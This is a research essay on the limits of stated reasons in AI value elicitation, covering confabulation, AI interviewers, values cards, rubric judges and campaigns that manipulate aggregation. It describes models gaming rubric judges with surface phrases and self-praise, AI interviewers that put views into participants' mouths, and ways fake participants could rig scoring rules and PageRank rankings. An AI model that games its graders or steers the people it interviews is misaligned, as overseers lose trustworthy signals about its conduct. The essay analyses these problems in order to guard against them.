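People may also lack a reason because they have had little practice giving one. According to *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, people learn that taboo acts are wrong without discussing why, so they have little to draw on when someone asks. Whether people can give a reason also depends on what they are asked. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded less often when justifying their judgement of a person who committed a harmless but offensive act than when justifying their judgement of the act itself. This gives some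 support to the moral graph interviewer's fallback of asking about someone the participant admires.

### When explaining changes the choice

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested what happens when people give their reasons before making a choice rather than after. Students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Some listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating them, while others simply rated them. The ratings of students who had not listed reasons had an average correlation of about 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with about 0.11 for those who had. In a second study, analysing reasons led students to choose university courses that matched expert opinion less closely.

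Experts are a questionable standard for taste, since a student may have good reason to prefer a jam that experts dislike. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson and colleagues, 1993) used a better standard, the students' own later satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home. Those who first thought about their reasons tended to choose a different type from the others, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than the others were. The researchers suggest that these students focused on features that were easy to put into words, and that their original feelings returned over time.

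Expecting to defend a choice can also influence it. In *Choice Based on Reasons* (1989), Itamar Simonson studied two ways an extra option affects people's choices among the others. A product becomes more popular when it falls between two extremes, because people can defend it as a compromise. It also becomes more popular when a shop adds a similar but clearly worse product, because people can easily point out that it is better than the new one. Both effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choice to others.

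The second effect may depend on how researchers present the options. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Frederick, Lee and Baskin found that it usually occurred when numbers described every feature, but not when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. Chatbot answers are not lists of numbers, so the effect may be weak when people compare them. An annotator who has to justify each choice might still favour an answer with citations over a warmer one, because citations are easier to point to.

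Developers therefore face a trade-off over when to ask for reasons. Explaining first may change what annotators choose, but if they choose first, they may invent an explanation for a choice they made on other grounds. Telling annotators before they choose that they will have to explain afterwards may have some of the same effect as having them explain first. A developer could measure these effects by randomly assigning annotators to explain before choosing, explain afterwards without warning, or not explain at all.

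### Reasons meant for an audience

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that the main function of reasoning is to persuade other people and to judge their attempts at persuasion, which would explain many of these findings. If so, we would expect people to look mainly for arguments on their own side, to settle for weak ones until somebody objects, and to judge other people's arguments more carefully than their own.

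*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) used choice blindness to test this. Participants explained their answers to reasoning problems and later evaluated what they thought were other people's explanations, one of which was their own. Of those who didn't recognise it, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to do so when their answer had been wrong. This suggests that an interviewer could check stated values by showing people their own reason a few weeks later, without saying whose it is, and asking whether they find it convincing.

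A reason meant to persuade also depends on who will read it. Paid annotators know that the developer may review their comments, so someone who picked the shorter answer because they were tired may write that it was "clear and concise". Psychologists call this social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Anonymity can encourage people who know their stated reason is false to be honest, but it doesn't help those who confabulate, because they believe the reason they give.

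Royzman and colleagues checked whether students who generally try to make a good impression were more likely to condemn the siblings. The correlation was close to zero (0.02), but this is weak evidence against a link because the sample was small and students' answers to the ten questions measuring the tendency were not very consistent with one another. The check also did not test whether students chose respectable-sounding reasons for their judgements.

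### A reason one stands by

All of these experiments treat a stated reason as a claim about what caused a choice. A philosophical reply is that a reason may deserve to guide an AI system because the person endorses it, whatever caused the original judgement. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who takes a drug but wishes the craving did not move him. The craving explains what he does, but he endorses the desire to stop, so someone who wanted to help him would not simply give him the drug.

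Suppose a shopper says she chose a pair of stockings because it was soft, when she actually chose it because it was on the right. She is wrong about why she chose it, but she may still care about softness, in which case a shop would serve her better by stocking softer stockings than by moving them to the right. Similarly, an annotator who criticised an answer as snarky may have preferred the other one because it was longer. If they still think that a chatbot shouldn't brush people off, a developer can reasonably use that principle.

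This reply works best when people say how a system should behave in general, as they do in PRISM and when they rate a rubric's criteria. A values card also records what someone sees as part of living well, although the interview often bases it on past choices. A participant can misremember such a choice and still describe a value they hold.

The reply works less well when developers use reasons to interpret labels. In Grounded Constitutional AI, a principle drawn from comments scores well only if it predicts which answers annotators chose. Suppose a principle about respect and a principle about length are each relevant to 100 pairs. Annotators endorse the respect principle, but it predicts only 50 of their choices, while the length principle predicts 70. The scoring rule gives respect 50/109, or 0.46, and length 70/109, or 0.64, so the method would favour length over the principle annotators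 endorse. Reward models trained with a bonus for matching human explanations have a related problem, since the explanation and the label may support different answers.

Endorsement can also be unstable. The people who defended reversed opinions in the park endorsed one view on paper and the opposite one minutes later. If a developer treats whatever someone currently endorses as their value, a false summary of what they said could change that value. The students who regretted their posters had presumably endorsed their reasons too. A developer who relies on endorsement needs to check that it lasts and that it doesn't depend on a mistake about what the person said earlier.

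The reply also doesn't address answers that people give to look good. Two participants may both write that a chatbot should challenge their opinions, yet keep choosing answers that flatter them. Their records are identical, but one sincerely wants to be challenged and regrets those choices, while the other wrote what seemed like the right thing to say. Following the written reason helps only the first person.

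People who express themselves easily also have an advantage, whether their reasons are causes or endorsements. Under CoVal's full scoring rule, someone who turns a concern into five criteria, each rated +10, can contribute 50 points, while someone who cares just as much but writes only one contributes 10. With comparison labels, each person has one vote per pair, however well they can explain their choice. Giving each participant the same total weight to divide among their criteria would remove the advantage of writing more, but it would not help someone who dislikes an answer and can't say why.

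## How much of a stated value comes from the AI that asks, writes and scores?

In most reasons-based methods, a language model asks the questions, writes up the person's answer, combines it with other people's answers, and later judges whether a chatbot's reply fits the result. At each step, the model can add to what the person meant or leave part of it out, even if the person knows their own reasons and reports them honestly.

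Suppose a participant tells an AI interviewer, "I don't want a chatbot to preach at me." She may be thinking of tone, religion, or a doctor who once lectured her about her weight. The value recorded from her statement depends partly on the model.

### Asking

The interviewer might reply, "Respecting people's autonomy is so important. When has someone respected yours?" The participant hadn't mentioned autonomy, but now she will probably look for a memory that fits the word.

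Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) recorded a similar exchange in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*. They studied all 428 turns by a voice interviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4o in conversations with 15 students about AI. One student said companies might use AI to generate data and to simulate a job for new employees. The interviewer replied that this "could definitely speed up learning processes" and improve accuracy, though the student had mentioned neither speed nor accuracy. The researchers distinguish praising someone's effort, which encourages them to say more, from endorsing a position they haven't settled on, which gives them an opinion. The interviewer did both, often in the same turn, though the researchers did not count the instances. Only one participant complained of anything like it.

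The same interviewer asked for an example or more detail in 4.9% of its turns. In 28.7% of the turns that contained a question, it asked several at once, despite instructions to ask one at a time. Participants often answered only the first. An interviewer like this may never find out whether the woman who dislikes preaching means tone or religion, so the model that writes up her answer has to guess.

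Human interviewers also vary, and few studies compare them directly with AI. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text chat with either an AI or a trained but non-expert person, both using the same guide. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. Raters found no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few participants, a gap of up to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale is still possible. The AI could write only follow-ups to a fixed set of main questions, so it had less room to steer than the interviewer in the moral graph trial. The researchers didn't test whether either kind of interviewer pushed answers in a particular direction.

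An AI's follow-up questions can produce more text without revealing more about the person. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025), Barari, Angbazo and colleagues report a survey experiment with 1,800 Americans. A chatbot's follow-up questions made answers to the opinion questions more specific and more likely to include an explanation. But compared with what everyone else had written, the added text was no more distinctive than people's first answers.

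The strongest evidence that a chatbot's leading questions can distort answers concerns memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), witnesses answered misleading questions about an event. False memories appeared in 36.4% of responses when a generative chatbot asked the questions, 26.8% when the chatbot followed a script, and 21.6% when the questions came in an ordinary survey. A week later, the figure for the generative chatbot was about the same, at 36.8%. The questions were deliberately misleading, so the figures don't show how often a neutral interviewer causes such errors, but they suggest that misleading questions distort memory more in a responsive conversation. Interviews about values are vulnerable to this too, because many values cards begin with a story about a past choice.

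A developer can check transcripts for leading questions. *SparkMe* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model scores each question by whether it introduces new content, takes something for granted or evaluates the previous answer. Only two questions from the system under study and three from a rival received the lowest score. That is encouraging, but the auditing model may not flag assumptions it shares with the interviewer.

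Transcripts can also miss people's discomfort. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) found that participants often waited until a survey afterwards to report uncomfortable questions instead of telling the AI interviewer. A developer could therefore ask people privately whether the interviewer attributed views to them that they hadn't expressed. Zhang, Kim and colleagues propose checking each question against the interview rules before the bot asks it. They haven't tested this, and it could lengthen the pauses that already bothered participants.

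### Writing

The model now writes a card called "Honouring Autonomy", about noticing moments when users can reach their own conclusions and the dignity they feel when they do. The participant reads the card, likes it and approves it.

Experiments on writing with AI give some reason to think that the wording affects her approval. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to favour one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side, and their own opinions moved towards it in a survey afterwards. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same on other social issues. Most participants did not notice the slant,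 and warning them about it, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

Those participants wrote their own text and could ignore the suggestions. A values card gives the model more control because the model drafts all of the text, but it is supposed to work from what the person said, not from an opinion chosen in advance. How far these differences offset each other is unknown.

Approval is also weak evidence because people readily accept flattering, general descriptions of themselves. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students the same personality sketch, taken mostly from an astrology book. The students thought the sketches were individual and based on a test, and they rated their accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average.

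Values cards are almost bound to be flattering, since they describe what someone sees as part of living well. They are also fairly general. Klingefjord and colleagues note that they can adjust how specific the cards are so that the cards apply to new situations, and participants in their trial picked cards from other scenarios as often as cards from their own. A card that suits many situations may also suit many people. If so, 89% of participants could feel well represented even if the interview captured little about each of them.

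Barari and colleagues measured how often people approve a model's account of what they said. Their chatbot sorted each answer into a category and asked the respondent to confirm it. When people explained why they thought the economy was doing well or badly, they confirmed 96.2% of the chatbot's categories. Human coders who read a sample of the answers agreed with only 66.7% of the categories they checked.

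If the coders were right, a third of the categories were wrong, and respondents must have accepted almost nine in ten of the wrong ones to reach an overall acceptance rate of 96.2%. A "yes" would then raise the probability that a category is correct from 67% to no more than 69%. Respondents may sometimes have known what they meant better than the coders did, so the true figures are probably better. But on all five questions respondents agreed with the chatbot more often than the coders did, which Barari and colleagues attribute to people's tendency to say yes.

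Letting people edit their cards helps only if they notice what is wrong. Developers could make errors easier to notice by printing the participant's own words beside each attentional policy they supposedly support. The woman who wanted her card restricted to Christians had said nothing about loyalty or blessing, so the space beside that policy would have been empty. But a model can attach a quotation that doesn't support the policy, so someone would still have to read both.

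### A recognition test

Asking people to pick out their own card is a better test than asking whether they approve of it. A few weeks after the interview, researchers would show each participant six cards without saying whose they are. One would be the participant's own, and five would come from strangers who discussed the same prompt. The participant would choose the card that best describes what matters to them.

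If people chose at random, about 17 in 100 would pick their own card, and the chance of 25 or more doing so would be about 2%. If 60 picked their own, the interviews must have recorded something particular to each person. With only 20, the cards might still be good guidance for a chatbot, but nobody could claim that they represent the individuals who approved them.

The strangers' cards should address concerns similar to those on the person's own card, because otherwise the test is too easy, but near-duplicates would make it impossible. The same model should write all six cards at the same length, so that people can't identify their own by its style. Researchers should also leave out anecdotes and unusual phrases, because people might pick their card by remembering the interview rather than by recognising the value.

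Participants could also rate how well each card represents them. If 89% say their own card represents them well and 80% say the same of a stranger's, most of the approval comes from features that all cards share. Participants could also rate a copy of their own card with one policy replaced by something they never said, to test whether they notice errors in the details.

Both charts in the blind comparison in *AI and My Values* described the same person, so the comparison doesn't show whether people can tell their own values from a stranger's.

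### Persuading

In the moral graph process, other participants next read one of GPT-4's transition stories and decide whether "Honouring Autonomy" is wiser than a rival card. Klingefjord and colleagues call the method's "susceptibility to model bias" an obvious drawback. Because GPT-4 also groups the cards, it influences which changes people vote on.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader, and then rated it again. AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions. When the debaters returned after eight hours of coaching, the gap was still 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate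 part of a £1 bonus to charity, and AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did.

The AI's advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from how much it says. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to human-length messages at human speed, it made about 12, and the advantage disappeared. Whether a persuader's claims were false had almost no effect on whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up.

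A transition story is a much weaker means of persuasion than these conversations. It is a short text with few factual claims, readers can't get answers to their objections, and an older model wrote it. Still, the restricted AI moved opinions by nearly 10 points, and a smaller change could decide many arrows in the moral graph, because each arrow had no more than 15 votes on average. Suppose 45% of Americans would call a value wiser after reading a neutral description, and GPT-4's story raises that to 55%. The chance that at least 8 of 15 voters approve the arrow then rises from 35% to 65%.

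Participants also vote immediately after reading the story, when its influence is probably strongest. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of transition stories fades in the same way, the graph records judgements that many voters no longer hold. Asking a sample of voters again, with only the two cards and no story, would show how many of the graph's arrows they still support.

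The simplest check on the stories is to reverse them. One group reads about someone moving from "Honouring Autonomy" to "Caring Guidance", and another reads an equally polished story about someone moving the other way. If 60% of the first group and 25% of the second say the person became wiser, people prefer "Caring Guidance", but if the figures are 60% and 55%, they are mostly responding to the stories. Researchers could also have people write some of the stories, or use several models, and discard any arrow that depends on the writer. Human writers would have biases too, but these would differ from one writer to the next, whereas GPT-4 wrote every story in the trial. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report trying any of these checks.

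### Summarising

Other methods turn the participant's statement into a principle, perhaps "Respect the user's autonomy." That principle could justify a chatbot that declines to give any advice, which the participant never asked for.

Researchers seldom measure how much meaning a summary loses. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) warns that AI interviewers may leave out relevant details when they summarise, and treats the accuracy of its own interview records as untested. A small audit in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much meaning rubrics lose when rewritten. The researchers rewrote existing rubrics to have exactly six criteria each, checked 50, and judged that 47 had kept their core intent.

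That is 94%, but a statement may go through several rewrites, as comments do in Grounded Constitutional AI. If each of two steps independently preserved the core intent 94% of the time, 88% of statements would still have it after both. A check for core intent also does not cover the qualifications that distinguish one person's view from another's.

Unusual answers are the most likely to be lost. In Barari and colleagues' survey, human coders judged that 10% to 40% of answers, depending on the question, fit none of the available categories, but respondents chose "None of the above" less than 5% of the time. They accepted the standard categories the chatbot gave them, so the categorized data don't show how many answers fit poorly.

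Having people do the summarising would not necessarily prevent this, because developers also ask human reviewers to merge lists and delete whatever seems subjective or inessential. Linking each principle to the original statements would at least let readers see what was removed. Researchers could then test the summary by showing the principle to people who haven't read those statements and asking them what a chatbot should do in a few specific cases. If they would let it give a gentle sermon and the participant would not, the principle doesn't convey what she meant.

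### Writing the rubric

A developer could ask a model to turn the principle into a rubric for one prompt, but models are not yet good at working out what people would require of an answer. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers with known human preferences. The researchers chose difficult pairs, such as ones where the worse answer was longer or looked more polished. Experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers. Language models then had to pick the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric the model had written, or with the experts' rubric. The table gives the accuracy of three of the seven models.

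| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Every judge scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with its own, on a test where guessing would score 50%. Stronger models have appeared since, but the gap was almost as large for the best judges in the study as for the weakest.

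One user asked what savings of 120,000 would come to over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model's rubric treated the request as a calculation and checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3%. It left out the more important requirement, that the answer not make things up.

Across five methods for generating rubrics, models recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria they wrote matched none of the human ones. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, although some may be reasonable demands that the experts didn't think of. The accuracy figures are stronger evidence that the human lists were better, because the judge and the procedure stayed the same.

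Generating more rubrics did not help. GPT-4o mini scored 48.0% with 4 sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric and 58.0% with its own full rubric. This suggests that a few reasons from people help more than many from a model. Combining rubrics from different models might work better than sampling one model repeatedly, but if the models all miss the same requirements, their agreement would be misleading.

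### Applying it

Even with the human rubrics, accuracy levelled off at around 85%. Some of the remaining errors probably reflect real disagreement about which answer was better. In others, the judge had a correct rubric and misapplied it. One rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that answer B didn't provide one, then chose B anyway because it explained the problem better. Another rubric required the answer to name a real professional American football quarterback. The judge found that both answers failed, and picked one because it met four of the five criteria.

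In both cases the judge let other strengths outweigh a requirement that the author had considered essential. The same could happen to the woman who doesn't want preaching. She may be unwilling to use a chatbot that preaches, while a judge accepts a preachy answer because it is accurate and well organised. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues suggest marking which criteria are binding, but they did not test whether judges would then treat them as binding.

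Judges are also less reliable on the kind of criterion that values tend to produce. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard for training smaller judges, and checked 600 of those verdicts by hand. With criteria weighted by importance, their own verdicts matched GPT-4o's 90.9% of the time. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity rather than factual requirements, and a value-based criterion such as "doesn't preach" is even softer.

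Small error rates add up over a whole rubric. If a judge had an independent 9% chance of misjudging each of six criteria, it would get at least one wrong in about 43% of answers. Many of these errors would cancel out or leave the better answer ahead, but training can exploit errors that consistently favour one kind of answer.

### Learning to satisfy the letter

Suppose the rubric includes the criterion "Respects the user's autonomy", and the judge accepts any answer containing "It's entirely your choice", even if a lecture follows. Before training, 85% of the model's answers lecture openly, 5% mention choice and then lecture, and 10% don't lecture. Passing the criterion earns one point. Training changes these shares to 22%, 26% and 52%, under the formula used earlier for sycophancy with a pressure of β = 3.

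The model has improved and now avoids lecturing in about half of its answers. But the judge passes 78% of answers, up from 15%. The gap between the judge's figure and the true pass rate has grown from 5 points to 26, although the judge is no worse than before. If the disguised lectures also met other criteria, such as giving thorough advice, they would become even more common.

The self-praise that models have learned in rubric training similarly convinces the grader that a criterion is met. High scores after training therefore need an outside check. Xie and colleagues raised a model's average rubric score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643 by training it against a small judge. That shows how efficiently a model can learn to meet written criteria, but we can't tell from the score alone whether people would find the answers equally improved.

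Rezaei and colleagues protect a rubric from gaming by adding criteria during training. Models trained this way did well on tests that used only the original rubrics, and on public benchmarks that included science and mathematics questions with definite answers, so the gains did not come only from meeting the new criteria. But a language model writes those criteria, typically about eight per prompt, while the human rubrics for general questions contain about ten. Over 40% of the items in the enlarged rubric therefore come from a model. This may not matter for a question about carbon dioxide, but for a question about abortion it would give the model a large say in what counts as a good answer, unless people review the criteria it adds.

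### Swapping the model

None of these studies measures how much of a values card comes from the model and how much from the person. Researchers could estimate this by interviewing people twice, several weeks apart. Half would have the same model both times, and half would have a different model for the second interview. Independent readers would then see each person's first card and try to pick out that person's second card from a set of six, all from second interviews with a single model.

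Suppose readers match 70% of the cards when the model stays the same and 50% when it changes. The change of model accounts for the 20-point difference. The errors that remain when the model stays the same come from people changing their answers, chance variation in the interview, and cards too general to tell apart.

Two models trained on similar text may share a slant, which this comparison would miss. A third group could have a human interviewer who also writes the second card, with readers choosing among human-written cards. If the group that switched to a human produced noticeably different values overall, such as fewer cards about autonomy, that would suggest that the models or the human interviewers share a slant.

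## Can an organised campaign manipulate stated reasons more easily than comparison labels?

The models that interview participants and write their values cards can slant a card without anyone intending it. Political groups and companies also have a motive to shape a widely used chatbot's values on purpose. A campaign could persuade real participants, pay them to lie, or invent participants. Its success depends on how easily someone can fake a reason and on the rule that combines everyone's answers.

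### Slogans and satisfaction

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that the values on their cards are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate" for someone who has never lived by them. A rousing speech can get someone to say that children need discipline, but it gives them little to add when the chatbot asks what they noticed the last time they set a child a rule.

The researchers thought that ideological participants might see the interview as an attempt to convert them. To test this, they had a language model rate each participant's opening message from 1 to 5 for ideology. A message counted as more ideological if it repeated slogans and ignored the details of the question, passed judgement on other people's lives, or tried to persuade the reader. The researchers sorted the messages into three groups and compared the groups' average answers to a later question, "Did the values you submitted and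 voted for express what you care about?" They found no correlation between ideology and these answers, so apparently the ideological participants didn't see the interview as an attempt to convert them.

However, the question measures satisfaction, not resistance to manipulation. An activist who had planted a slogan in the moral graph would also say that it expressed what they cared about, so the result would look the same whether the interview had removed the ideology or left it in. Participants also overwhelmingly gave high ratings, which left little room for a difference between the groups to appear. The ideology rating would also fail to detect a campaigner careful enough to avoid slogans.

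The researchers did not test the process against people who set out to cheat, since their claim covers only well-meaning participants.

An experiment on resistance to manipulation would need an actual campaign. Researchers could show a campaign video to a random half of the participants, then collect comparison labels and values cards from everyone. Suppose the video raises the share who choose the answer it promotes from 50% to 60%, but raises the share whose card supports that answer only from 50% to 52%. The interview would then have removed most of the video's effect. If both shares rose by ten points, participants would probably have found personal reasons for a position they had just picked up from the video, much as people in the choice-blindness studies defended opinions they had never held.

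### Lying about a reason to change the result

Real people can also misreport their reasons to get the result they want. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) compares two ways for a group to decide. In premise-based voting, the group votes on the reasons and derives the decision from them. In conclusion-based voting, the group votes only on the decision.

Their example is a university committee that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. The same problem can arise with a chatbot. Suppose three people agree that it should give legal advice only if its advice is usually accurate (p) and users would check it before acting (q).

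| | Accurate (p) | Users would check (q) | Give legal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | yes |
| Sara | yes | no | no |
| Tom | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If everyone votes honestly, the chatbot may give advice under premise-based voting, because each reason wins by two votes to one, but not under conclusion-based voting, where advice loses by two votes to one.

Under premise-based voting, Sara can block the advice by voting against p, even though she believes it, because only Ruth would then support p. Sara gains if she cares about the decision. If she cares more about the group judging each reason correctly, she loses, because the group now rejects p, which she thinks is true, and still accepts q, which she thinks is false. Under conclusion-based voting, nobody can gain by lying, since a false vote can only move the decision away from what the voter wants.

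Dietrich and List call people like Sara outcome-oriented in the first case and reason-oriented in the second. They prove that premise-based voting gives reason-oriented people no incentive to lie. Some supporters of deliberative democracy expect people to be reason-oriented when they discuss a question together, while economists often expect them to be outcome-oriented. Dietrich and List treat this as an empirical question. An organised campaign is likely to be outcome-oriented, because it exists to obtain a result.

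A campaign's members may even agree with everyone else about the facts. Dietrich and List imagine the owner of an oil company who believes that carbon dioxide emissions cause global warming but wants the group to deny it, because accepting it would raise the company's taxes. Asking the owner for reasons would not help, since the owner would choose which reason to state for its effect.

Outcome-oriented people can also make the two voting methods produce the same decision. In the example, Sara and Tom never do worse by denying both reasons, and sometimes do better. If they do this, p and q both fail by two votes to one and the chatbot gives no legal advice, as under conclusion-based voting. But the group has recorded that the chatbot's advice is inaccurate and that users wouldn't check it, although for each claim, two of the three people believe it is false. A developer who used those reasons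 to decide whether the chatbot should give tax advice would start from two errors that a record of the decision alone would not have contained.

Comparison labels resemble conclusion-based voting because they record only the result. A rubric is closer to premise-based voting because participants judge criteria and a formula determines which answer scores higher. But the advantage of conclusion-based voting applies to a single yes-or-no decision. With three or more answers, raters can gain by misreporting their choices, as A's supporters could in the earlier Borda example by claiming to prefer C to B.

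Changing the voting rule doesn't fully solve the problem. Dietrich and List prove that a rule is immune to this kind of manipulation only if the group's view on each statement depends solely on people's views on that statement, and extra support for a statement never counts against it. Premise-based voting isn't immune because the decision depends on votes about the premises. When reasons are connected as they are here, only a dictatorship can be immune while also accepting every consistent set of opinions, allowing each statement to pass or fail, and always giving a complete and consistent verdict.

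A group can make manipulation harder by leaving some questions undecided. If it also votes on the rule connecting the reasons to the decision, it can require each verdict to have the support of more than three quarters of its members. With 100 participants, a verdict then needs at least 76 votes, so a small campaign would struggle to force a false one through. But 25 people could block any verdict by withholding their support.

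### One author's criterion

CoVal's scoring rule uses the fourth root of the number of raters, so a criterion that one person wrote and rated +10 contributes 10 points, the same as one that 16 people rated +5 on average. Other participants couldn't vote down written-in criteria because they never saw them.

Suppose honest ratings give answer A 30 points and answer B 36. A campaign that wants A to win needs only one fake participant, who writes a criterion that only A satisfies and rates it +10. A now has 40 points to B's 36. Dividing both totals by the highest achievable score does not change the order.

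Ready-made criteria are harder to manipulate because everyone who sees the prompt rates them. If 16 people give a criterion an average of +6, their ratings add up to 96. A campaign would need ten fake participants, each giving it −10, to bring the average below zero. It would have more influence by writing its own criteria instead.

A campaign also scores more under the formula if it divides its support. If 16 fake participants all rated one criterion +10, that criterion would contribute 10 × 2, or 20 points. If each of them instead wrote the same demand in different words, and the developer kept all 16 versions, those versions would contribute 160 points in total. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, so it offers little protection against this.

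Hitzig and colleagues use language models to remove written-in criteria that are unclear, contradictory, too subjective or irrelevant to the prompt. These checks filter out careless entries, but a planted criterion that is clear and on topic would pass them. The researchers present CoVal as an experimental tool for studying disagreement and diagnosing models, and don't claim it can withstand an attack.

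The merging step in CoVal-core, the shorter version, should stop a campaign from gaining much by rewording one demand. But a criterion rated +10 by its author alone has the highest possible average rating, so the selection step that follows could favour a planted criterion over one that 16 people rated +6, unless merging or human review prevented it. A planted criterion that got through would be one of four that each count for a quarter of an answer's score.

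A developer could give less weight to criteria with few raters. Grounded Constitutional AI adds 9 to the denominator when it scores a principle, and a similar correction here would multiply each average by n/(n + 9), where n is the number of raters. The lone +10 would then contribute 1 point, and the +5 from 16 people would contribute 3.2. But this would also reduce the weight of an honest participant who thought of something everyone else missed.

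It would be fairer to show each written-in criterion to other participants before counting it. If 16 of them rated the planted criterion −2, its average rating would fall from +10 to about −1.3. An unusual but sensible concern would keep most of its weight, because others would recognise its importance once they saw it.

### Invented cards in a moral graph

Participants in the moral graph do judge one another's values, but the method ranks cards with PageRank, which spammers have long manipulated on the web. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues, 2018) models this manipulation as a game between a search engine and a spammer. The spammer can create pages for free, choose where they link, and buy or hack existing pages at a cost. The spammer tries to get as much of the total score as possible for their pages.

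In ordinary PageRank, the imaginary reader sometimes jumps to a page at random, so every new page gets some visits, which it can then pass on. We can see how this would work in a moral graph by adding a card F with no arrows to the earlier example, in which arrows run from B to A and from A to D. The table shows the scores when the reader follows an arrow 85% of the time.

| Card | No attack | Two invented cards point to F | F and one invented card point to each other |
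|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| F | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

F starts tied with B for last place. With two invented cards pointing to it, F receives 1 + 2 × 0.85 = 2.7 times as many visits as a card without incoming arrows, while D receives about 2.57 times as many. F therefore moves narrowly ahead of D, although no honest participant has judged it wiser than any other card.

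The last column shows a stronger attack that needs only one invented card. A reader who reaches F moves back and forth between it and the invented card until the next jump, so both cards collect visits. In a moral graph, this would require people to judge each of the two cards wiser than the other. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the arrows in the one loop they found, and doing the same here would remove the attack's advantage.

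Two other features make the moral graph harder to attack than the web. Website owners choose their own links, but an arrow between values needs the approval of a majority of the participants who vote on it. Deduplication also merges cards whose attentional policies have the same meaning, so a campaign can't simply submit one card 50 times.

Neither safeguard is very strong when few people vote. The trial's arrows averaged no more than 15 votes each. Suppose 6 of 15 honest voters approve an arrow that a campaign wants. Four fake participants who vote yes would make it 10 out of 19, a majority. These participants would also have a good chance of seeing the right story, because Klingefjord and colleagues show participants the stories closest in theme to their own values. A fake participant who submits a card resembling F is likely to see stories about F or its neighbours.

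The Meaning Alignment Institute's stricter rules discard arrows on which voters disagree too much. This makes it harder for a campaign to get an arrow accepted but easier to remove one. If 13 of 15 honest voters approve an arrow, 11 fake participants would have to vote against it to deny it a majority. If the developer discards any arrow that at least 30% of voters oppose, four fake participants would be enough, because they would raise the opposition to 6 of 19 voters.

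A campaign may also be able to exploit deduplication. Participants whose values match an existing card see that card instead of a new one, so a campaign that arrived early could choose the wording that honest participants later approve. The matching conditions are strict, so the wording couldn't differ much from what those participants meant, but they are also least likely to notice small differences.

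A campaign could also submit a card that repeats a popular card's concerns and adds one of the campaign's own. Honest voters might approve it, since a wiser value may be one that balances an old value with something else. If they understood the card when they approved it, the campaign has persuaded them openly and the graph has worked as intended. It would be manipulation if the added concern were worded harmlessly but had an effect that voters didn't foresee.

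Klingefjord and colleagues suggest replacing GPT-4's transition stories with real ones from participants' conversations, partly to make the process more robust. This would reduce the model's influence, but fake participants could then supply the stories used to persuade other participants.

### Starting from verified people

Farach-Colton and colleagues show that no ranking method can resist a spammer unless it starts with some pages known to be outside the spammer's control. Otherwise the spammer could copy the whole network, and no one could tell from the links which version was real. Ranking only the trusted pages would keep the spammer out, but it would also exclude almost every honest page.

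One compromise is to make the imaginary reader always restart from a trusted page. Untrusted pages can still score well if the reader reaches them by following links from trusted ones. In the moral graph, a developer could trust cards whose writers had proved they were real people, without judging whether their values were good. If B, A and D were the only trusted cards, the reader would restart only from them and would never reach the two invented cards or F. F would then score zero, and D would score 0.47, as it did in the original graph.

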